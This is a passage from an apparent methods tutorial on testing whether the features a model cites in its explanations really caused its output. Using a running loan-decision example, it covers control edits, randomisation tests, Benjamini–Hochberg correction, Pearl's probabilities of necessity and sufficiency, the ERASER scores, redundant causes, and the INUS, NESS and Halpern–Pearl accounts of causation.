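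Mistakes in classifying the responses also shrink the measured effect. If the model that classifies them has a 10% error rate in each direction, a true difference of 50 percentage points will be measured as 40.

### Control edits

Even when a small standard error rules out luck in the sampling, almost any edit might have moved the output. Some decisions are so fragile that a model may change its answer because a line is longer or a new name appears.

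A *control edit* tests for this. It changes a feature not under test, and it resembles the main edit in size and kind. To test the sentence "The applicant has no guarantor", the tester adds a named guarantor to the application. A suitable control adds a named emergency contact. Suppose a model rejects the original application in 24 of 30 responses, and consider two possible results:

| Version | Rejections, first case | Rejections, second case |
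|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Guarantor added | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Emergency contact added | 21 of 30 | 8 of 30 |

In the first case, the guarantor edit lowered the rejection rate by 60 points. The control edit lowered it by only 10, which is within the noise, so the guarantor evidently mattered. In the second case, adding any named person had nearly the same effect as adding a guarantor, so the tester has no evidence that the guarantee itself affected the model's decision.

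A control can also fail if the model uses the feature that the tester assumed was irrelevant, so several controls are better than one. Luo and colleagues dealt with a related problem when they measured how often models that follow a hint mention doing so in their explanations. The score they used corrects for answers that would have switched to the hinted option by chance.

### Randomisation tests

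With enough control edits, the comparison becomes a formal test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, developed one for methods that highlight the words a model supposedly relied on. They keep the highlighted words, delete or replace all the others, and measure how much of the original prediction survives:

> score retained = (score with only the highlighted words − score with no text) ÷ (score with the full text − score with no text)

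In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. The score is 0.72 with only the highlighted words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", and 0.50 with no text. The highlighted words therefore retain (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79 of the prediction. Any two words might retain as much, so the researchers draw 50 random sets of two words and repeat the calculation for each. If the highlighted words retain more of the prediction than 46 of the 50 sets do, their *win rate* is 92%.

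The *p-value* is the probability of doing at least this well if the highlighted words were no better than a random choice:

> *p* = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) ÷ (number of random sets + 1) = (1 + 4) ÷ 51 = 0.098

Adding the ones counts the highlighted set among the possible sets, so the p-value can never be zero. Basu and Chakraborty treat a win rate of 92% as strong evidence. For a single text, the p-value suggests weaker evidence, because a random set would do this well about one time in ten.

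Comparing against random sets changed many of the verdicts. In an experiment on written reasoning, the researchers compared their test with an older benchmark, ERASER, which measures how much the output suffers when the important parts are removed but has no random comparison. Their test and the ERASER measure disagreed in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those disagreements only ERASER gave a positive verdict. Removing random parts often did as much damage as removing the supposedly important ones.

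To use this idea on a cited feature, the tester has to turn it round, editing the feature and leaving the rest alone:

1. List passages of the input that the sentence doesn't cite and that are about as long as the cited one.
2. Choose some of them at random and make the same kind of edit to each.
3. Measure how far each edit moves the output.
4. Calculate *p* from the number of control edits that move the output at least as far as the edit to the cited feature.

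The edits must be the same kind because the kind of edit can determine the result. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons, the highlighted words won 86.4% of the time when the researchers deleted the other words, but only 42.6% of the time when they replaced them.

The randomisation test needs a long input. The loan application has only three other features, and with three controls *p* can't fall below 1 ÷ 4. The test also takes many runs, since 50 controls with 30 responses each come to 1,500 runs for one sentence of an explanation. It measures whether the cited feature matters more than others, which is stricter than most explanations require. If the model relies on ten passages and the explanation cites the least important of them, the explanation is true, but editing the cited passage will still change the output less than editing any of the other nine that are among the controls.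 The test therefore best fits claims that use "mainly", while a few well-chosen controls are usually enough for a plain "because".

### Testing many sentences

Each test has some chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If that chance is 5% and a tester checks 20 sentences that all cite irrelevant features, the probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Trying several replacement values for one feature also counts as several tests if the tester reports only the largest change.

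The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Basu and Chakraborty use the less strict *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of findings that are false below a chosen level, here 10%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 10% × 1 ÷ *m*, the second with 10% × 2 ÷ *m*, and so on, where *m* is the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all the smaller ones.

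Suppose five sentences give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the first three sentences pass. Dividing 10% by five would set a limit of 0.02 for every sentence, and only the first two would pass.

Small randomisation tests may not produce *p*-values low enough to pass the correction. With 50 random controls, *p* can't be lower than 1 ÷ 51, or about 0.02. In a batch of 20 sentences, the first limit is 0.005, so one true citation on its own could never pass, however large its effect. The tester would need at least 199 controls.

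Neither correction prevents a wrong "no effect" label, so the tester also needs enough responses to detect a real effect. The tester should fix the number of responses in advance, because adding more until the result looks clear will eventually produce a "finding" from noise.

### A label with three values

A label with only two values forces every noisy result to count as either an effect or the lack of one. It is better to choose a margin, the smallest change that matters for the purpose, and use three labels:

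- **Effect found.** The whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin, the result survives the correction for multiple tests, and the control edits moved the output clearly less.
- **No effect found.** The whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.
- **Undetermined.** Anything else, including results from edits that failed their checks.

The 15 points from CHIVE's lower cut-off are a reasonable starting margin, though the number isn't special. A bank concerned about 5-point differences between groups of applicants should use a 5-point margin, which requires nearly 800 responses per version when rates are near 50%.

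Suppose a language model replaces the stand-in, sees the original loan application, and gives the same three-sentence explanation. The tester collects 30 responses per version, sets a margin of 15 points, and computes intervals with Newcombe's method. When the tester edits the emergency contact as a control, 29 of 30 rejections remain.

| Cited feature | Rejections before | Rejections after | Fall in rejection rate | 95% interval | Label |
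|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 90 points | 71 to 97 | Effect found |
| Missed payments | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 points | −11 to 11 | No effect found |
| Short time in the job | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 17 points | 2 to 34 | Undetermined |

The third sentence needs a new, larger test because the interval includes changes on both sides of the margin. The second sentence has a clear result, but "no effect found" describes only this edit. It doesn't yet show that the citation is false, because the low credit score may be enough to keep the rejection in place.

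## Testing whether a cited feature is necessary, sufficient or both

All the edits so far remove the cited feature and leave the rest of the input unchanged. This tests only whether the feature is *necessary*, meaning that the output would have been different without it, other things equal. The original loan applicant's missed payments are not necessary, because the stand-in still rejects the application without them. They may still be *sufficient*, meaning that their presence ensures rejection across a stated range of changes to the rest of the application. To find out, the tester has to leave them in and change something else, or add them to an application that lacks them.

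### Two tests of sufficiency

The *keep-and-vary test* has four steps.

1. Decide which other features may change, and to what values. Each combination is a *background*.
2. Keep the cited feature and run the model on every background, or on a random sample of them.
3. Count how often the original output survives.
4. Replace the cited feature and repeat the count on the same backgrounds.

Step 4 is easy to forget. Suppose a tester keeps the applicant's short time in the job and varies only the credit score. The stand-in rejects every version, but this doesn't show that the short time is sufficient. The stand-in would also reject every version with a long time in the job, because the missed payments and the lack of a guarantor are still there.

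Pawar and colleagues' reverse test keeps one client feature and masks the others. It is a keep-and-vary test with only one background, which is nearly empty. Masking so many features brings back the problem of unnatural inputs, so replacing them with ordinary values is usually better.

The *transplant test* starts with inputs that lack the cited feature and received the other output. The tester adds the feature and counts how often the output switches. In the missed-payments example, the tester adds missed payments to the clean records of approved applicants and counts the rejections.

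Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, ran removals and transplants on a small classifier of film reviews that wrongly labelled the text "read book forget movie" positive. They wanted to transplant words from this text into a row of filler tokens, but the classifier also labelled the usual filler positive, so no transplant could have switched the label to positive. They used the word "plate" as filler instead. "Read", "forget" and "movie" were then jointly sufficient for a positive label, and each was necessary, because replacing any one of them in the original text made the label negative.

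Their other example shows how much a result can depend on the surrounding words. The classifier correctly labelled "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. When all the other words were fillers, either "choose" or "even" was enough for a negative label. But when the researchers replaced "choose" in the original text, the label switched to positive although "even" was still there, so "even" was not sufficient among the review's other words.

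### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned both ideas into probabilities. Let *X* be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *Y* be 1 if the output occurs. *Y*(*X* = 0) stands for the value that *Y* would have if *X* were 0. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation* (1999), defines the *probability of necessity* (PN) and the *probability of sufficiency* (PS), which in this notation are

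> PN = *P*[ *Y*(*X* = 0) = 0 | *X* = 1, *Y* = 1 ]
>
> PS = *P*[ *Y*(*X* = 1) = 1 | *X* = 0, *Y* = 0 ]

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the output would not have occurred without the feature, among cases that have both. It corresponds to removing the feature from an input. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the feature would have produced the output, among cases that have neither. It corresponds to transplanting the feature into an input that lacks it.

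For the loan rule, suppose that missed payments, a low credit score and the lack of a guarantor each occur independently with probability 1/2. There are then eight equally likely kinds of applicant. The rule rejects the three kinds who have no guarantor and have missed payments, a low score or both.

| Cited feature | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Two kinds of rejected applicant have them. Without them, the rule would approve one. PN = 1/2 | Three kinds of approved applicant lack them. With them, the rule would reject one. PS = 1/3 |
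| No guarantor | All three kinds of rejected applicant lack a guarantor. With one, the rule would approve all three. PN = 1 | Four kinds of approved applicant have a guarantor. Without one, the rule would reject three. PS = 3/4 |

The short time in the job scores zero on both.

Pearl also defines the *probability of necessity and sufficiency* (PNS), which is the probability that the output would occur with the feature and would not occur without it. In *Probabilities of Causation: Bounds and Identification* (2000), Tian and Pearl restate his formula relating the three quantities, which also serves as a check on the arithmetic:

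> PNS = *P*(*X* = 1, *Y* = 1) × PN + *P*(*X* = 0, *Y* = 0) × PS

For missed payments, the formula gives (2/8 × 1/2) + (3/8 × 1/3) = 1/4. This is correct because missed payments change the outcome only for applicants with a good score and no guarantor, who are a quarter of the total. For the lack of a guarantor, the formula gives 3/4.

### Why the two sufficiency tests can disagree

A keep-and-vary test of the missed payments, run on all four combinations of score and guarantor, finds two rejections in four, while the transplant test gives 1/3. The transplant result is lower because that test uses only applicants whom the rule approved. Two of the three kinds it tests have a guarantor, which prevents missed payments from causing a rejection, compared with half of all applicants. Both tests give 3/4 for the lack of a guarantor, because the rule approves everyone who has a guarantor, so testing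 only approved applicants excludes none of them.

The gap can be much wider. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, imagines a fire that breaks out only if someone strikes a match and there is oxygen in the room. If one coin flip decides whether both are present or neither is, striking a match in a randomly chosen room causes a fire half the time. But a room without a fire never has oxygen, so striking a match there never causes one. The match scores 1/2 on a keep-and-vary test and zero on a transplant test.

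A tester who reports that a feature "is sufficient" should therefore say which test they used. Keep-and-vary suits a claim that the feature is generally enough to produce the output, while the transplant test suits a claim that adding the feature would turn an approval into a rejection.

### The choice of backgrounds

Treating each feature as a fair coin flip makes the arithmetic easy, but it doesn't match real applicants. Suppose instead that 10% have missed payments, 10% have a low score and 5% have a guarantor, still independently of one another. Three of the four numbers change, even though the bank's rule is the same.

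| | Fair coins | More realistic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments: PN | 50% | 90% |
| Missed payments: PS | 33% | 94% |
| No guarantor: PN | 100% | 100% |
| No guarantor: PS | 75% | 19% |

With fair coins, the lack of a guarantor looks like the stronger cause on both measures. With the realistic applicants, it is still always necessary, but removing the guarantor from an approved application seldom leads to a rejection, because few approved applicants have another problem. Pearl uses the same pattern to explain why people blame a fire on the match and not the oxygen. Both are necessary, but oxygen is nearly always present and struck matches are rare, so the match has a PS close to 1 and the oxygen a PS close to 0.

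The correct column depends on what the result is for. A bank that wants to know how its program treats its own customers should use realistic frequencies. A tester who wants to know what the rule does with each field has more reason to try all combinations equally often, since a rare background can reveal a dependence that doesn't appear in common ones.

### Averages and the single applicant

None of these probabilities shows whether the explanation given to the original applicant is true. The PN of 1/2 for missed payments averages over rejected applicants with a good credit score, who would get the loan without the missed payments, and those with a low score, who would not. The original applicant has a low score and would still be rejected without the missed payments.

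PS is further from the individual case because it describes only applicants who lack the feature and were not rejected, while the original applicant has the feature and was rejected. Pearl similarly associates necessity with a particular event and sufficiency with the general tendency of one type of event to produce another.

The tester can make the sufficiency test more specific to the applicant by holding some of the applicant's actual features fixed. If the application still has no guarantor and only the credit score varies, the stand-in rejects both versions with missed payments but only one of the two without them. The missed payments are then sufficient *in the circumstances*, meaning when those features stay fixed. The choice of range can decide the result, because every feature passes the first three steps of the keep-and-vary test if everything is held fixed, while no single feature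 in the loan rule is sufficient if everything can vary. The tester should therefore write down the range before the first run, with a reason for each feature that stays fixed.

### When the model answers at random

Language models are also harder to test because the tester can see what one run did, but not what the same run would have done with a different input. Tian and Pearl show that how often the output occurs before and after an edit still puts limits on the probability of necessity (PN), as long as nothing that affects the output also determines which runs have the feature. The tester meets this condition by choosing which runs have the feature.

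In the earlier example, a model rejects 24 of 30 applications without a guarantor and 6 of 30 with one. If these rates, 80% and 20%, are exact, the same 100 runs would produce 80 rejections without a guarantor and 20 with one. Adding a guarantor would therefore leave at most 20 of the 80 rejections in place and turn at least 60 into approvals, so PN is at least 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. It could be as high as 100%, if all 20 rejections with a guarantor came from runs that would have ended in approval without one.

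A single figure for PN requires an assumption. If a guarantor never turns an approval into a rejection, PN is exactly 75%. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, assume instead that a variable's random outcomes under different settings of its causes are independent of each other, which would make PN 80% here. They acknowledge that this assumption isn't always appropriate. The lower limit is enough for most purposes, and is easy to calculate by dividing the fall in the rejection rate by the original rate.

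### Scores for highlighted text

Researchers who study highlighted text have long used graded versions of the same two tests. The best-known pair of scores comes from a benchmark of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced in *ERASER*:

> comprehensiveness = model's score with the full text − its score without the highlighted words
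>
> sufficiency = model's score with the full text − its score with only the highlighted words

The "score" is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. High comprehensiveness means the answer depended on the highlighted words. Low sufficiency, despite its name, is the good result because it means the highlighted words alone preserve the answer.

In Basu and Chakraborty's film review example, the score was 0.78 with the full text and 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive", which gives a sufficiency of 0.06. If the score without those two words were 0.70, comprehensiveness would be only 0.08, because "witty" would still support a positive label. The two words would then be nearly sufficient for the score but hardly necessary.

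Both scores are sensitive to how many words a method highlights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found this problem in newer "soft" versions of the scores, which blank out words at random but are more likely to keep those with higher importance values. A method that assigns high values to many words keeps more of the text, which by itself raises its sufficiency score. On film reviews, randomly assigned importance values kept 80 words on average and scored 0.132 for soft sufficiency, where higher is better. Six established methods kept 8 to 21 words and scored 0.032 to 0.089.

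When the researchers made every method keep the same expected share of words, random values had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models tested. On the matching comprehensiveness score, random values still did better than at least two established methods on each model. Equal retention therefore corrects the comparison but does not show that the methods work well.

Explanations written in sentences have the same advantage when they cite many features. An explanation that names every field in the loan application always passes a test that keeps the cited fields and varies the rest, because nothing is left to vary. A fair test compares the cited features with other sets of the same size.

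### What an ordinary "because" claims

Researchers disagree about whether "the bank refused the loan because the applicant has missed payments" claims necessity, sufficiency or both.

Legal practice supports testing for necessity. As Pearl notes, a plaintiff has to prove that the damage would not have happened but for the defendant's action. Necessity also deals well with unusual events. A shot fired at a person from 1,000 metres will normally miss, so it has little general tendency to kill. But if it does kill, we hold the shooter responsible, because the victim would otherwise have lived. A necessity test also needs only the original input and one clean edit, so the tester doesn't have to justify a choice of backgrounds.

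The necessity test accepts some poor explanations and rejects some features that the rule uses. Oxygen passes because a house fire needs it, though hardly anyone would offer it as the explanation. The original applicant's missed payments fail, even though the rule uses them, because the low score is also enough for a rejection.

Watson and colleagues consider sufficiency the main quantity of interest in most applications. They also point out that Pearl's necessity is a kind of sufficiency, because a feature is necessary for a rejection if its absence is sufficient for an approval. On this view, the test depends on which output the reader cares about. An applicant who wants to reverse the decision needs to know what would be sufficient for an approval, while someone who wants to explain the rejection needs to know what was sufficient for it.

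Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, gives a loan example that supports sufficiency. A bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. One applicant has an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. The income is enough whatever the savings are, but it isn't necessary, since the savings would also have been enough. "The bank approved the loan because of the applicant's income" still seems true, and it is useful because the applicant learns that they can spend their savings without endangering the loan, but that this would no longer be safe if they moved to a job that pays 200,000.

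Sufficiency alone also accepts some absurd explanations. In another of Beckers's examples, a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out, and the building survives. Given working sprinklers, the fire was sufficient for the building's survival. But the absence of a fire would have secured the same result without relying on the sprinklers. Beckers therefore counts a feature as an *actual cause* if it meets two conditions:

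1. It belongs to a set of actual features that secures the output and has no superfluous members.
2. Some other value of the feature could not have taken its place in an explanation at least as good.

The first condition is enough when the input features don't influence one another, as when a tester edits each field of a form separately.

This definition correctly classifies all three sentences of the original loan explanation. Missed payments and the lack of a guarantor together guarantee a rejection, whatever the credit score and the time in the job, but neither does so alone, so both citations are true. The citation of the short time in the job is false, because any set of features that guarantees the rejection would still do so without it.

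Pearl argues that adequate explanations should respect both necessity and sufficiency, since the oxygen shows what goes wrong with the first alone and the long-distance shot what goes wrong with the second. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for machine learning. A set of features can preserve the output while important features remain outside it. The paper therefore searches for a small set that minimises a weighted sum:

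> *α* × (distance from the original output when only the set is kept) + (1 − *α*) × (distance from the average output when the set is removed)

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. A limit on the size of the set stops the search from choosing every feature. This test of necessity is stricter than checking whether the decision flips, because removing the set must leave the model's output close to its average when nothing is known about the input.

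The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature. In the loan rule, for example, if missed payments and the lack of a guarantor ensure a rejection whatever else changes, no edit that leaves both in place can reverse it. So if a tester finds that one set of features appears to ensure the output, but editing a feature outside that set reverses it, either an edit was faulty or the backgrounds in the sufficiency test did not include that change.

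Requiring every feature cited after "because" to be both necessary and sufficient seems too strict, since it would make the sentences about missed payments and the income of 250,000 false. Beckers's definition fits ordinary use better. Removal still makes sense as the first test, because in a program that always gives the same output for the same input, any single feature that passes it also counts as an actual cause. A feature that fails the removal test needs a sufficiency test before anyone calls the sentence false. Requiring both is appropriate when an explanation advises someone what to change, as in "clear your missed payments and you will get the loan". That advice is sound only if the missed payments are necessary for the rejection and a clean record remains sufficient for approval if the applicant's other details change before the next application.

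### The four possible outcomes

The table combines a removal test with a keep-and-vary test. A feature is "sufficient" here if keeping it produces the output being explained across all the stated backgrounds and replacing it does not. The first row uses the earlier applicant with two missed payments, no guarantor and a good credit score. The other rows use the original applicant.

| Necessary? | Sufficient? | Loan example | What the tester can say about the sentence |
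|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Missed payments of the applicant with the good score, across different scores with no guarantor | True on either reading. In these circumstances, the feature decided the output. |
| Yes | No | No guarantor, across all payment records and scores | True, but the feature needed help from others. "The only reason" would be false. |
| No | Yes | Missed payments of the original applicant, across different scores with no guarantor | True if "because" means that the feature helped to secure the output. False if it means that the output would otherwise have been different. |
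| No | No | Short time in the job, across all payment records and scores with no guarantor | No support on either reading. Probably a false citation, unless the feature matters only in combinations or backgrounds that the tester left out. |

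## When the output does not change because causes are redundant

Two sentences of the original loan explanation still have no final label. Editing the missed payments did not change the rejection, and neither did editing the short time in the job, although the rule uses the payment record and ignores the job. The missed payments and the low credit score are *redundant causes*, meaning each can produce the rejection without the other. Removing only one therefore does not change the output. To find such causes, the tester needs a *joint edit*, which changes two or more features at once.

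### Joint edits and minimal sets

The application has four features, which form six pairs.

| Features edited together | Output | Does one of the two edits give the same output alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, credit score | Approve | No |
| Missed payments, time in the job | Reject | No change to explain |
| Credit score, time in the job | Reject | No change to explain |
| Guarantor, missed payments | Approve | Yes, the guarantor |
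| Guarantor, credit score | Approve | Yes, the guarantor |
| Guarantor, time in the job | Approve | Yes, the guarantor |

Clearing the missed payments and raising the credit score together turns the rejection into an approval, though neither edit does so alone. This supports the sentence "The applicant has missed payments". It also refutes the claim in the longer explanation that the credit score played no part.

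In the last row, the edit includes the job and the output changes, but naming a guarantor is enough by itself to change the output, so the row does not support the sentence about the job. A joint edit is evidence about every feature in it only if the set of edited features is *minimal*, meaning that editing the whole set changes the output and editing any smaller set inside it does not. Without this condition, a tester could "confirm" any feature by adding it to an edit that already changes the output. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of an arsonist who lights a match and sneezes before a fire starts. The minimality condition excludes the sneeze from the cause.

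Four features allow 15 different edits, counting singles, pairs, triples and all four at once. Ten change the output, and each of the ten includes the guarantor or both the missed payments and the score. These are the only two minimal sets, so larger edits add nothing new. The short time in the job belongs to neither set, so no joint edit needs it to change the output, and the sentence that cites it is false.

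Which sets are minimal depends on how the tester divided the input into features. If the tester had merged the payment record and the score into one concept, "credit history", as one might do with entangled concepts, a single edit would have reversed the decision and no redundancy would have appeared. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, a causal claim is likewise true or false only relative to a chosen set of variables, and they think people should argue about which set describes the case better.

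### Overdetermination, preemption and repetition

In three situations, editing two features together changes the output but editing either one alone does not. In *overdetermination*, both causes act. In *preemption*, one cause acts, and the other would have acted if the first had been absent. In plain repetition, the text states a single cause twice.

In the usual example of the first two, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which flies through the space where the bottle was. In both cases, the bottle would have broken even if Suzy had not thrown.

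Repetition is the easiest of the three to recognise. If the tester edits the missed payments out of the form but the cover letter still apologises for them, the model may still reject the application, just as it does with redundant causes. The tester can tell the two cases apart by reading the edited application, because an apology for missed payments contradicts a clean payment record, while a low credit score is consistent with one.

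Reading the input doesn't help to separate overdetermination from preemption. Suppose one bank's program always reads both the payment record and the score, while another's reads the payment record first and skips the score if it finds a missed payment, as it does for the original applicant. Like the rule and the lookup table earlier, the two programs always give the same decision, so editing the input can't distinguish them. Beckers shows more generally that various notions of actual cause that normally differ become indistinguishable when one treats the input features as causally independent of each other.

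The difference can matter a lot to the person who gets the explanation. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects all women. Alice has a low score, and the bank rejects her. It would still reject her if only her gender changed, because she would then fail the credit check, or if only her score changed, because it does not check women's scores. She gets the loan only if both change. Editing the inputs therefore gives the same results for "because of your credit score" and "because of your gender", although the bank never looked at her score.

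Urbaniak and colleagues reach the right answer by holding fixed a fact about the process, that Alice did not fail a credit check. If her gender is then changed, she gets the loan. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, handles Suzy and Billy the same way. A description that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke can't show whose rock broke it, so he adds variables for whose rock hit. In a language model, these variables would be steps of its internal computation, which a tester who can only edit the input can't access.

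When the evidence fits both situations, the tester still has to decide what to report. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) proposes a useful default. Under his "principle of presumption", we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. The tester has no such evidence for the original loan applicant, so both the payments and the score should count as contributing. For Alice, the bank's written policy is independent evidence, and it would show that the sentence about her score is false.

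### Counterfactual dependence

Testing one feature at a time follows the philosopher David Lewis's influential 1973 account of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) quotes his definition, under which an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred given C and would not have occurred without C. In this sense, the loan rejection depends on the lack of a guarantor but not on the missed payments.

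Lewis knew that an effect doesn't always depend directly on its cause, so he also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of events connects them and each event depends on the one before. This definition still doesn't count the missed payments as a cause. The rule can be split into two steps, first checking whether the applicant has "missed payments or a low score" and then checking for a guarantor. The result of the first step is the same without the missed payments, so no chain of dependence starts from them. Halpern and Pearl make the same objection with an example of two fires approaching a house. The fire that arrives first burns the house down, but the house would have burned down anyway, and no chain of dependence connects that fire to the outcome.

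### INUS conditions and the NESS test

An older approach is to check whether a feature belongs to a combination that was enough for the result. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, since a fire also needed flammable material and the absence of a working sprinkler. But it was a necessary part of a combination that was sufficient. Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

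To apply this to the loan, we can write the rule as a list of minimal sufficient combinations:

> Reject = (missed payments AND no guarantor) OR (low credit score AND no guarantor)

The missed payments are an INUS condition because they are a necessary part of the first combination but aren't enough by themselves. The low score has the same role in the second combination. The lack of a guarantor appears in both combinations, so it is also necessary for the outcome, which Mackie's definition allows. The short time in the job appears in neither.

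Mackie requires more than this before we say that a factor *caused* a particular event. The factor and the rest of its combination must have been present, and every sufficient combination without the factor must have been absent. The missed payments fail the second requirement because the applicant also had a low score and no guarantor. On Mackie's full account, redundant factors are therefore INUS conditions but not causes. He says the account captures an important part of what people mean by "caused", but not what they mean on every occasion, so it gives only weak grounds for calling the sentence about missed payments false.

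The lack of a guarantor passes because it is part of both causes, each of which was enough to produce the output. The injury in one of Mackie's examples is necessary for the same reason. A cricketer who is both a good batsman and the wicket-keeper gets injured, so he can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, but the injury was part of both, so it was necessary for the loss.

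The legal scholar Richard Wright kept the idea of a sufficient combination without the demand that no other combination be present. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, he built on Mackie and on earlier legal work when he proposed in 1985 that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. In practice the test has three steps:

1. Find a set of features that the application actually has and that is sufficient for the rejection.
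2. Remove the cited feature from the set.
3. If what remains is no longer sufficient, the feature is a cause.

"Missed payments and no guarantor" is sufficient, and "no guarantor" alone isn't, so the missed payments are a cause. The low score passes the test in the same way. The short time in the job fails it, as it did under Beckers's similar definition. Most readers would want these results. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly accept it once they know about it.

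The NESS test is no better than joint edits at detecting preemption if its sufficient sets contain only input features. Alice's low score is sufficient for her rejection whatever her gender, so the test classifies the score as a cause even though the bank ignored it.

### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl return to the question of what would have happened, but they let the circumstances change first. For the missed payments, their reasoning goes like this:

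1. Raise the credit score, contrary to fact.
2. Check that the bank still rejects the application with the missed payments in it. It does.
3. Clear the missed payments. The bank now approves the loan.

Once the score is no longer low, removing the missed payments changes the output, so they are a cause. The same reasoning with the two features swapped shows that the low score is also a cause.

The change in step 1 may create a dependence that wasn't there. Suppose an applicant has a clean payment record, a low score and a guarantor. The bank approves the loan, and the explanation credits the clean record. A tester who removes the guarantor and raises the score will find that the clean record now decides the outcome. But for the real applicant, the clean record had no effect because the score was low, and only the guarantor secured the approval. The original 2001 definition would still count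 the clean record as a cause. Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample with this structure, and the 2005 version fixes the problem by requiring the output to stay the same even when only some of the changes in step 1 are made. If the tester removes the guarantor and leaves the score low, the bank no longer approves the loan, so the clean record doesn't qualify as a cause.

Halpern's 2015 version is stricter and simpler. Features outside the proposed cause can be held only at their actual values, so the tester can't raise the score to test the payments alone. The cause is then the pair, and each feature by itself is only *part of a cause*. When input features don't influence one another, finding causes under this definition is the same as finding minimal joint edits.

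The explanation can still be true if the missed payments are "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense. He sees an argument for each version of the definition. The earlier versions match how we would talk about each feature, while the 2015 version separates cases where either feature is enough from cases where both are needed.

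| Account | Missed payments | Low credit score | No guarantor | Short time in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis: dependence | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Mackie: INUS condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mackie: "caused" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wright: NESS | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
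| Halpern, 2015 | Part of a cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Not a cause |

All the accounts give the same answer for the guarantor and the job, and differ only on the redundant pair. For a tester, the 2015 version seems the most useful because it keeps the information that either feature can substitute for the other.

Changing other features along with the cited one can also give awkward results. Suppose a bank approves an applicant with a clean record, a high score and a guarantor. Removing the guarantor changes nothing, but removing the guarantor and adding missed payments leads to a rejection. The guarantor therefore counts as part of a cause of the approval, although this applicant never needed one. Halpern discusses a similar case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. He finds it not so unreasonable to call the antidote part of the cause of survival,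 but concedes that intuitions may differ, and suggests giving less weight to imagined situations that are less normal than the real one. A tester can avoid much of this trouble by reporting all the changes made. "The guarantor would have mattered if the applicant had also missed payments" is accurate and lets the reader judge how relevant the guarantor is.

Dyrkolbotn raises a different objection. Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison, and Jane gives him half a dose. Under the 2015 definition, Jane is not even part of a cause, because Julie could have saved Bob by giving nothing. But if Julie's only other option was to give half a dose, saving Bob would have required both women to act differently, and Jane becomes part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on Julie's options.

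In an edit test, whether a feature belongs to a minimal set of edits that changes the output can depend on the replacement values chosen for the other features. Suppose a bank rejects anyone with two or more missed payments in total, and an applicant has missed two on a credit card and one on a phone bill. If the tester changes the credit card figure to zero, the bank approves the applicant, and the phone bill belongs to no minimal set. If the tester changes it to one, approval also requires changing the phone bill figure to zero, so the two features form a minimal pair. The tester should therefore try more than one value for the other features before deciding that a cited feature is irrelevant.

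### Redundancy in neural networks and in their inputs

Mueller argues that researchers who study the inside of neural networks face the same problem. They often switch off one component at a time, such as a single neuron, and leave it out of their explanation if the output hardly changes. If two components do the same job, switching off only one has little effect, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that neither matters. Mueller expects this to happen systematically, because engineers can remove many parts of a trained network without much loss in performance. Researchers have also found backup components that take over when the main one is disabled, which is a form of preemption.

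The same logic applies to input features, but the evidence on how often redundancy occurs covers only model components. Inputs probably contain redundancy too. For example, people who miss payments tend to have low credit scores, and a persuasive application or complaint usually gives several reasons for the same conclusion.

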